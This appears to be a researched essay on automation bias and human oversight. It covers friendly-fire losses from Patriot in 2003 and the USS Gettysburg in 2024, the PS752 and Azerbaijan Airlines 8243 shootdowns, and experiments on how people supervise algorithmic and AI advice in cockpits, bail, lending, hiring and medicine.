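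That figure is a poor guide to how often Patriot makes mistakes. One fewer shootdown would have made it 10%, and one more, 25%. If the launches were independent trials, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. The figure also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. Central Command told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that Patriot had not engaged another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. If US units had engaged those too, the share would have been 2 in 17, or 12%, with the same two aircraft lost.

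Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,500. Mistaken launches were still a large share of all launches, because friendly flights outnumbered the ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. With so many flights, even a very small chance of misclassifying each aircraft was enough to produce that share.

A Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot from August 2003 to June 2004 and identified three shortfalls. The first was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second was that air-defence systems shared too little information. Officials tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft routinely exchanged and matched their tracks, but the necessary links did not exist, so a battery could be "very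 much alone".

The third shortfall was how the Army operated Patriot. The system was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust its software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

More operator control would not have been enough by itself. The first two shortfalls left the battery crew that fired on the Tornado without good enough information to make much use of a power to refuse.

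### "One minute of panic"

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. They traced the shootdowns to what they called undisciplined automation. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing whether people could do it. Bainbridge had warned of almost exactly this in industrial plants. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army had neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it.

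Training consisted largely of drills, and inexperienced people often filled key posts. This led to automation bias, which the Army had encouraged by telling operators to trust the system. The Army's board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" to entrust to people with so little training.

The team reconstructed its explanation from documents and interviews, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode, and a member of the inquiry later told him that he had predicted everything. The published version, in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), came out after the shootdowns, so the prediction is hard to check. A later test of new Patriot software provides better support, because crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often.

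Hawley concludes from this history that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". A person who doesn't know when the system is likely to be wrong has no basis for stopping it, and so will nearly always let it fire. US policy required positive human control over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined this, and in his experience developers thought "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement.

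The argument fits the shooting down of the F/A-18 better than that of the Tornado. A more expert tactical director would have known that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode. The RAF inquiry considered the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, although their training had focused on generic threats and not on false alarms. With more practice at false alarms they might have waited, but they would still have lacked the Mode 1 codes and a data link.

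### Hawley's remedies

The simplest remedy was a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like keeping the launchers on standby, it prevents automatic firing, but operators give their approval directly instead of through another action.

The Army also tested a larger command post, similar to the control room on an Aegis cruiser, because it had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and began teaching operators how to question the system's classifications.

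Hawley argued that crews should learn from difficult and ambiguous cases, with experts to coach them, until they knew from experience when to trust the system. Gaining that experience takes years, but the Army kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. He also wanted developers to test a weapon together with its crew while they could still change the design. A demonstration of the new training went well, but the Army did little to follow it up. In 2017 he reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

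He had also become less confident that training could solve the problem, because people are poor at monitoring automatic systems. He was no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He expects accidents of this kind to remain possible whatever the Army does.

### The case for leaving it on automatic

Hawley still does not want to abolish the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on approving every shot may be overwhelmed, and trusting the system too little could then lead to deaths, just as trusting it too much can. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas in 2003, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board called this a substantial success.

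A compromise that lets the system fire by itself at ballistic missiles but requires approval for all other targets protects aircraft only if the computer can reliably tell them from missiles. The batteries that fired on 2 April were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, and the error was in how the system classified its target.

Better evidence would therefore help more than another approval step. With narrower criteria, working IFF and tracks shared with other radars, the computer would classify fewer friendly aircraft as missiles, without responding more slowly to real missiles. Commanders can also restrict the automatic mode to times when they expect a heavy missile attack, and keep friendly aircraft out of the area while it is on.

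### Losses since 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one aircraft after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other aircraft.

The ship had been defending against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's inquiry, the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they tagged the two jets as "unknown". They also wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, were working properly.

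TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both systems had been failing for weeks and that nobody had told the people on watch that IFF was down. The Gettysburg uses Aegis, as the Vincennes did. The Vincennes crew misidentified the airliner in 1988 although the computer had tracked it correctly, whereas the Gettysburg crew was getting bad information from its equipment in 2024. A Navy officer said the IFF problem affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

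The inquiry still held the captain responsible for the decision to fire, because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify it. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a colleague makes a mistake. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer supervising the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The two launches were about a minute apart, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet.

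The next case may have involved a fighter pilot rather than an automatic weapon. On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the US war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which many readers would take to mean missile batteries. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was the suspected cause. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single fighter fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. If so, a pilot probably chose each target. The Associated Press was still attributing the losses to Kuwaiti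 air defences in December (Toropin, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, 2026).

On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and a drone boat picked him up. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", the Pentagon's current term for "friendly fire". *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the other aircraft was probably also an F-16 and that both were defending ships against Iranian missiles and drones. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. Central Command is still investigating and has not explained how one pilot targeted the other, so faulty IFF, a misleading display and human error all remain possible.

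## Flights PS752 and 8243: airliners taken for missiles or drones

The Patriot crews of 2003 shot down military aircraft in a war zone. Two later crews, operating short-range air-defence systems, fired at scheduled airliners near the airports the planes were using. An Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 outside Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. A Russian crew almost certainly hit Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 near Grozny on 25 December 2024, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died. The Iranian operator fired without the approval he was supposed to get from his superiors. The Russian crew's commander wrote that he got his orders by phone.

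### Forty-five seconds outside Tehran

Most of what outsiders know about PS752 is in two documents. *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) is a factual report by investigators at the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran. *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), from Global Affairs Canada, is by a forensic team of Canadian officials who had access to classified intelligence but not to the missile crew.

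At about 2 a.m. that day, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by US troops, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack and had moved mobile missile units to positions around Tehran. One of them, at Bidkaneh to the west, was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and missiles and a range of 12 to 16 km. The Tor dates from the 1980s. Its rule-based software marks objects that meet set criteria as targets, and in this case a person decided whether to fire.

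In the Iranian investigators' account, four things went wrong in turn:

1. After the unit changed position, its crew failed to realign it with north, so every direction on its display was 107 degrees too high. (Iran's final report, in 2021, put the error at 105 degrees.)
2. PS752 took off at 6:12. The operator detected it at 6:13:56 and tried to report it to a coordination centre 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through.
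3. He classified the aircraft as a threat.
4. At 6:14:41 he fired. His orders were to hold fire if he could not reach the centre.

The first warhead exploded beside the airliner 18 seconds after launch. The radar still showed the target on the same path, so the operator fired again at 6:15:11, 30 seconds after the first shot. The airliner crashed at 6:18. Iran's investigators concluded that the second missile probably had no effect on it, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*.

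General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the investigators' timeline, the operator had 45 seconds from detection to launch, including 20 after the failed message. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second would cover 12 km in 48 seconds, so if the target had been one, he could hardly have waited longer. Hajizadeh also said the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night. None arrived, but the reports would have led the operator to expect one.

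### What a wrong heading does to a radar picture

Compass directions run clockwise from north, so east is 90 degrees and south is 180. An error of 107 degrees turns the whole radar picture clockwise by that amount.

| | True value | Value with the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the aircraft from the unit | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) |
| Course of the aircraft | 309° (northwest) | 56° (northeast) |
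| Angle between its course and a line straight to the unit | 14° | 14° |
| Distance, speed and altitude | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The Iranian report gives the false course as 52 degrees, but 309 plus 107, minus 360, is 56. Binnie noticed in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that the report's own map also shows 56.

PS752 really was flying almost straight towards the missile unit, because the unit was close to the route aircraft take when leaving the airport. But the misalignment made the aircraft appear to the operator to be coming from the direction of Iraq, where Iran had just attacked US forces. With a correct heading, he would have seen it approaching from the direction of Tehran's international airport, which would have been easy to explain.

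Nothing on the display would have looked out of place, because it showed every object rotated by the same angle, and their distances, speeds and positions relative to one another were still right. To find the error, an operator needs a direction from another source, such as a landmark outside the vehicle or a known aircraft's position on another radar. A sharp operator might have wondered why one aircraft after another seemed to come from the same spot in the southwest. Otherwise, the operator depended on the command centre to catch the error, and he couldn't reach it.

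The operator had other evidence that the misalignment didn't affect. An airliner climbs after take-off and is much larger than a cruise missile. But Canada's experts thought his main screen probably showed only a symbol for an unidentified object, and they didn't know how precisely this version of the Tor displayed altitude. Some Tor models have a camera that might have picked up the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark. Some also have an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, but Russian IFF uses a different radio band from civilian transponders, so the two may not be able to communicate. PS752's transponder was working normally until the first missile exploded.

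### What Canada accepted and what it rejected

The Canadian team accepted most of the story about the operator. It thought the misalignment was likely and that he had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat, and it found nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without permission. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, or that jamming or a cyberattack had cut the link to the centre. The team considered an overloaded network plausible but could not confirm that he had tried to call.

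The team rejected the conclusion that one man's errors explained the disaster. According to Iran's final report, the unit moved 100 metres at 4:54 and stayed on standby until 6:07. The team doubted both claims, because a Tor would normally drive such a short distance under its own power and would not need realigning afterwards, and a unit on the highest alert was unlikely to have sat inactive for over an hour. The team thought the unit had probably been operating for about six hours.

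Nine other flights had left the airport that morning before PS752, four of them after 4:54. If the unit was misaligned and switched on, it would have shown those aircraft in the wrong place too, and its commanders should have noticed that its reports didn't match their own picture of the air traffic. On this reading, they had several chances to correct the error before anyone faced a 45-second decision. The argument is good, but it rests on an inference because Iran has not released the unit's recordings.

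Iran's only safeguard for flights leaving Tehran was to require military approval before they started their engines. The air-defence coordination centre approved PS752 at about 5:54, roughly 20 minutes before the launch, so people in one part of the air-defence network knew what the aircraft was. Binnie points out that the centre might have recognised the mistake if the operator's message had arrived.

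The order to hold fire if the centre did not reply was a sensible default, but the equipment did not enforce it. Engineers could build a lock that prevents a launch until the centre sends a code. This would probably have saved PS752, but it would also let an enemy stop every battery from firing by jamming the link, which is presumably why armed forces are reluctant to install one.

By 2021 Iran had indicted ten people without naming them. A Tehran court sentenced ten people in April 2023, and the unit's commander received the longest term, 13 years. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain did not regard this as justice and took Iran to the International Court of Justice that July. In January 2024 they opened a second case at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Its council rejected Iran's challenge to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed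 to the International Court of Justice.

### Two missiles over Grozny

Flight 8243, an Embraer 190, was flying from Baku in Azerbaijan to Grozny in southern Russia during a Ukrainian drone attack. It lost its GPS signal, and its captain gave up on landing in poor weather and decided to return to Baku, according to an Azerbaijani ministry statement in Orda.kz's *Azerbaijan's Digital Development and Transport Ministry Comments on Crashed Embraer 190 Investigation*.

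Something struck the aircraft twice in quick succession at 8:13 a.m. Grozny time, according to Kazakhstan's preliminary findings, reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025). Investigators found holes in the tail, left engine and left wing, some of them regular rectangles, according to JAMnews' *Crashed AZAL plane was fully operational prior to Grozny*. The crew flew the damaged aircraft across the Caspian Sea to Kazakhstan, where it crashed about 3 km from Aktau, and 29 people survived.

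The most detailed account of the launch is a leaked statement by Captain Dmitry Paladichuk, who commanded a Pantsir, a Russian vehicle that carries short-range missiles and guns. Azerbaijani media published the statement in 2025. The Insider's *Russian officer’s report on December passenger plane strike published by Azerbaijani media* judges it most likely authentic, partly because Paladichuk confirmed in a recorded phone call that he had written it.

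He wrote that his crew went to full readiness at 5:40 a.m. His only reliable means of communication was a mobile phone with unstable reception, because nobody had connected the fibre-optic cable. At 8:11 the radar detected a possible target. He reported its position, altitude and speed to his division's command post and received an order by phone to destroy it. Fog prevented the optical sight from confirming what it was, and he reported that too. At 8:13:30 he told his operator to fire. The system indicated a miss, and he gave a second order to fire 18 seconds after the first.

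| | Distance | Altitude | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report to the command post | 7,000 m | 490 m | 118 m/s |
| First launch | 7,300 m | 697 m | 80 m/s |
| Second launch | 8,000 m | 1,300 m | 120 m/s |

The target was flying at 432 km/h, 8,000 metres away and at an altitude of 1,300 metres. The Insider mistakes the distance for the altitude when it argues that the crew should have known this was no drone, because drones don't fly that fast at 8 km. The speed is still far too high for the propeller drones that Ukraine mainly used, although some jet-powered ones can reach it. The target was also climbing and moving away, which is a stronger clue. That fits an airliner that has abandoned its approach and is odd for a drone attacking Grozny, though a drone could have been on its way to another target.

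If the statement is accurate, there were humans in the loop both in the crew and at the command post, and they did not prevent the error. The command post knew only the numbers that Paladichuk read out, and his only means of identifying the target was the order he got back. Each may have taken the other as confirmation. A second approval protects an aircraft only if the person giving it knows something the crew doesn't, such as which flights are due.

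Turan's *Badgering of Russian troops* relays an anonymous Telegram channel's account of the interrogations. According to that account, nobody had given Pantsir commanders the civilian flight schedules, and strong Russian jamming had stopped the aircraft from appearing on the display as friendly. In the same account, a second Pantsir crew at the airport recognised the airliner and held fire, but had no working line to the first crew. None of this is confirmed, and some details differ from Paladichuk's account, including the launch times and the kind of phone he used.

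### Was the Pantsir firing by itself?

Several outlets blamed an automatic mode within days of the crash. Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, cited the military website Defense Express, which argued that any human operator could tell an airliner from a drone by its size, speed and altitude, and that the Pantsir is advertised as having a fully automatic mode. Euromaidan Press (2024) made the same claim and said the Tor at Tehran had probably been firing automatically too. It added that the Pantsir's developers say the system has artificial intelligence, but that in practice it follows a simple rule of shooting at anything in range.

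This shows at most that the Pantsir could have fired by itself. The premise that a person would not make such a mistake is also weak, since the Vincennes crew mistook a climbing Airbus for a diving fighter. The more specific evidence suggests that people decided to fire. Paladichuk described giving his operator two separate orders, and Iran's investigators described an operator who tried to call his superiors, waited and fired. Both accounts come from militaries with reasons to present events in their own favour, but Paladichuk would have been better off blaming the machine than admitting that he gave the orders.

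The role of the Pantsir's software is still unknown. It may have labelled the aircraft as a threat before anyone gave an order, though the leaked statement contains nothing about such a label. A label at that stage would make the human approval a weaker check.

### An "unintended operation"

Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised to Azerbaijan and acknowledged that Russian air defences had been operating, but did not accept responsibility, according to Fortune's *Putin apologizes to Azerbaijan and admits Russian air defense was working* (2024).

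Kazakhstan is leading the technical investigation. In an interim statement in December 2025, its commission wrote that fragments of a warhead had "presumably" caused the damage, but that it could not establish what the fragments came from. The commission also found that hard metal objects had ruptured a pipe in one of the hydraulic systems, and it found no sign that the oxygen cylinders had exploded, according to Tengrinews' *AZAL plane crash near Aktau*. Azerbaijan's state news agency reported this under a headline saying that experts from several countries agreed the plane had been shot down (AZERTAC's *Joint opinion of experts of Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Russia, and ICAO* (2025)). That is probably true, but the commission did not go that far.

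Russia and Azerbaijan settled the matter on 15 April 2026, with compensation. Azerbaijan's English text of the *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) attributes the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace. The Russian state agency TASS translated the phrase as "an unintentional strike". An "unintended operation" could mean that the system fired by itself, while an "unintentional strike" sounds more like people hitting the wrong target. Neither version identifies who or what decided to fire. If Paladichuk's statement is accurate, the launches were intentional, and only the targeting of an airliner was unintentional.

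Azerbaijan also dropped its demand that Russia punish those responsible, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*, so a trial that might test these accounts is unlikely. In spring 2026, The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* reported that the technical conclusions would follow in the coming months. Kazakhstan appears not to have published a final report by early December.

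### Why drones make airliners harder to recognise

Air-defence crews could once treat slow, low-flying objects as fairly harmless. Missiles and attacking jets were fast, and radar designers filtered out slow objects to avoid tracking birds and cars. Long-range attack drones are small and fly low and slowly, so crews now have to look for threats at the same speeds and altitudes as light aircraft and airliners near a runway. The scores of harmful and harmless targets therefore overlap more than before.

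Some of the drones are light propeller planes that Ukraine has fitted with explosives and remote controls and flown deep into Russia. On radar, such a drone may look the same as a piloted plane of the same model. Air defences reportedly shot down a light aircraft near Kolomna, southeast of Moscow, in March 2026. If so, its speed and size would have given the air defence crew little help in telling it from a drone.

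Warning times are short because drones fly low enough to stay hidden behind hills and buildings, so a crew may first see one only a few kilometres away. Paladichuk's target was 7 km from his vehicle. Anything flying straight at him from there at 118 metres a second would have reached him in 59 seconds.

Jamming then removes some of the best remaining evidence. Defenders jam satellite navigation to send drones off course, but airliners use the same signals to navigate and to broadcast their position. Flight 8243 lost both GPS and its position broadcasts. Suppose that drones never identify themselves and that, on a normal day, one airliner in 100 fails to. A drone is then 100 times as likely as an airliner to be silent, so silence is strong evidence of a drone. If jamming silences 90 airliners in 100, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and silence is almost no evidence at all. A crew that still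 treats silence as suspicious is worse off than one that ignores it.

Alarm over drones has also led soldiers to shoot far from any front line. Danish soldiers fired 43 shots in September 2025, when reports of drones near airports and military bases had put the country on alert. Accounts differ on what they were shooting at.

### Closing the airspace

An airliner on the ground is in a safe state. If the authorities close the airspace around an alerted battery, a tired operator, a misaligned radar or a failed link matters much less, because there are few airliners to hit. In the threshold formula, closure makes harmless aircraft rare compared with hostile ones, so a crew can fire on weaker evidence and still seldom be wrong.

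Iran had more than four hours to do this. Its military rated the risk of misidentifying a flight from Tehran's airport as "low", and the risk on routes near the Iraqi border as "high" or "very high". Controllers began clearing traffic from four of the border routes at about 5:15, but Iran issued no official notice of this until hours after the crash, and Tehran's airport stayed open. The US aviation regulator had barred American airlines from Iranian airspace at 3:40 Tehran time, but Ukraine wasn't on its distribution list. One of the main questions in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) is why airlines were still flying there.

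Before the attack on the Iraqi bases, Iran might have kept its airspace open to avoid revealing its plans, but that reason no longer applied after 2 a.m. Stopping departures then would have delayed nine flights, including PS752. Departures resumed at 7:49, about an hour and a half after the crash, while officials were still blaming a technical fault.

At Grozny, too, there was enough warning to keep the aircraft in Baku or turn it back before it reached the jamming. Paladichuk's crew had been at full readiness for two and a half hours when it fired, and the flight from Baku normally takes about an hour. Kazakhstan's commission has a working group on how the authorities assess risks near conflict zones, including how civilian controllers and the military share information.

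Closing airspace does not protect military aircraft like those that Patriot crews shot down in 2003. Aircraft already in the air need somewhere else to land, and one that strays into closed airspace may be in more danger because crews will assume that anything there is hostile. If drones come every few nights, an airport that closes for each alert may be shut for a good part of the year, and officials will be tempted to wait a little longer each time before closing it.

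People also still have to decide to close the airspace, and Iran's officials had hours to do so but did not. A fixed rule would remove some of their discretion, for instance by automatically stopping civilian flights whenever a battery within range of an airport goes on high alert. Like a reactor trip, it would produce many false alarms, but most would only delay flights.

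## Experiments on people who supervise algorithms

A reviewer can catch many of a system's mistakes and still make its decisions worse overall. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and 200 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects half the errors, which leaves 100. But the reviewer also wrongly reverses 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 490 errors and brings the total to 590.

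Let e be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

(1 − e) × r < e × c, which means r < c × e / (1 − e).

If the algorithm gets 2% of decisions wrong (e) and the reviewer catches 50% of those errors (c), the limit on wrongful reversals is 0.01 / 0.98, or about 1% of sound decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the reviewer would correct 100 errors, so the review does more harm than good if it wrongly reverses more than 100 of the 9,800 sound decisions.

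| Software's error rate | Limit on wrongful reversals if the reviewer corrects half the errors | Limit if the reviewer corrects all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The more accurate the software is, the fewer mistakes a reviewer can make before adding more errors than they correct. Whatever the software's error rate, review reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of the reversals are right, and in the example only 100 of 590 are. This counts all errors equally, which isn't always reasonable. If each of the software's errors did about five times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the same reviewer would prevent about as much harm as they caused.

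Unlike a bank that has refused a loan, researchers running an experiment know the right answers, so they can measure these rates.

### Missed events and false prompts in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simplified flying task. The students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

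The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. Skitka reported to NASA, in *Automation*, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted them. Aviation Today (2000) reported these results as 41%, 3% and 65%.

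These figures are often quoted without the rest of the result. The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events, and on those events students with the aid responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for students without it. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses, compared with 84 for those without it. So the aid reduced the total number of errors but introduced some that people working alone seldom made. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm the new errors do.

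The students followed the aid when it was wrong, even though they underestimated how reliable it was. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

Professional pilots made a similar mistake in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, as Aviation Today also reported. The warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. They wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

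### Predictions about bail and loans

In the cockpit, people could check the right answer on another instrument, but someone predicting whether a borrower will default has no such check. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They asked 1,156 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each person assessed 40 real past cases.

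The researchers scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who predicts a 30% risk of default for a borrower who repays scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. The algorithms were models fitted to past cases and were about as accurate as tools in real use.

| Who made the prediction | Average score, bail | Average score, loans |
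| --- | --- | --- |
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw its prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw it and could revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who saw it and learned the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The algorithm's advice generally helped people, but they would have done even better by copying it. In nearly every version of the experiment, they did not rely on the algorithm more when its predictions were good than when they were bad, and their confidence did not predict their accuracy.

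They also responded differently to the same advice depending on the defendant's race. When the algorithm's prediction was higher than the usual unaided estimate, people who saw it moved about half of the way towards it if the defendant was Black and 12% of the way if the defendant was White. The algorithm itself did not use race, and a test of the model alone would have missed this bias.

The participants were not judges and had only a few dollars at stake. Real judges may behave differently, but they don't seem to simply follow such tools either. Green and Chen cite research from Kentucky and Virginia, where judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and relied on the tool less over time.

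### When people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the pooled results in standard deviations so that experiments scored differently can be compared.

On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large improvement. But it did worse than whichever of the two was better by 0.23. Both figures are correct, and an organisation can make its human review look like a success or a failure by choosing which one to quote. (The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because picking the better of two noisy scores tends to pick one that was lucky.)

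The averages include very different results. People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference clearly. Both used the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
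| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the errors of people and AI were independent, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the reviews. Combining their judgements could therefore have improved accuracy a lot in both tasks, but it did so only for the bird-watchers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the results well. If correct, it is bad news for oversight, because organisations tend to automate the decisions that software makes better than their staff.

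The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and algorithms did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer or missile operator does. They seemed to do better when people created something, such as text or an image, but there were only 34 results of this kind and the gain could be due to chance.

### Hiring and lending professionals

Many of these experiments used students or online workers, and professionals might be better supervisors. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, and the Commission published the full report in January 2025.

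Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people. The "job applicants" had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, and the "borrowers" had received money and decided how much to return. The professionals earned more if they picked job applicants who had done well or borrowers who had returned more.

About a third decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

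The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. They favoured women when they had no advice, neither sex with the fair model, and men with the discriminatory model. The discriminatory model also led them to discriminate against Italians. Their own biases still affected their choices under both models.

Participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they earned no more than the people who had no advice. The discriminatory model therefore made their choices more discriminatory without making them more accurate.

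The professionals were paid for performance, and the generic model was more accurate than the fair one (about 92% compared with 85%), so those who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether people will give up some accuracy for fairness than about whether they can spot hidden discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

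People seem to defer to an algorithm most when checking it takes effort and they have no view of their own, and to resist it when its advice contradicts something they already believe. This may explain why students followed 65% of an aid's wrong instructions while professionals largely ignored good advice. The students were busy with a joystick and had no opinion of their own about the gauges, whereas the professionals had time to think and preferences about whom to choose.

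### Language models as advisers

A University of Washington team found much stronger deference in a 2025 hiring experiment with simulated AI advice. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations indicated their race. The team set how biased the advice was, guided by biases it had measured in three common AI systems. Participants chose candidates of different races about equally when they had no advice or neutral advice, but with biased advice they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time.

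Most trials with real language models have involved doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, all of which used written cases:

- Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors either GPT-4 or conventional reference material. Their diagnostic scores were 76% and 74%, which is not a significant difference, although GPT-4 did much better by itself.
- Goh and colleagues (2025) tested decisions about patient care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.
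- Everett and colleagues (2026) built AI into the diagnostic process, as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but again the combination did not clearly beat the AI.

This is close to what Vaccaro and colleagues found with older kinds of AI. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the gap between doctors and AI on written cases has probably grown. But written cases remove one of a doctor's main advantages. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and ask more questions, and may notice something that isn't in the written record.

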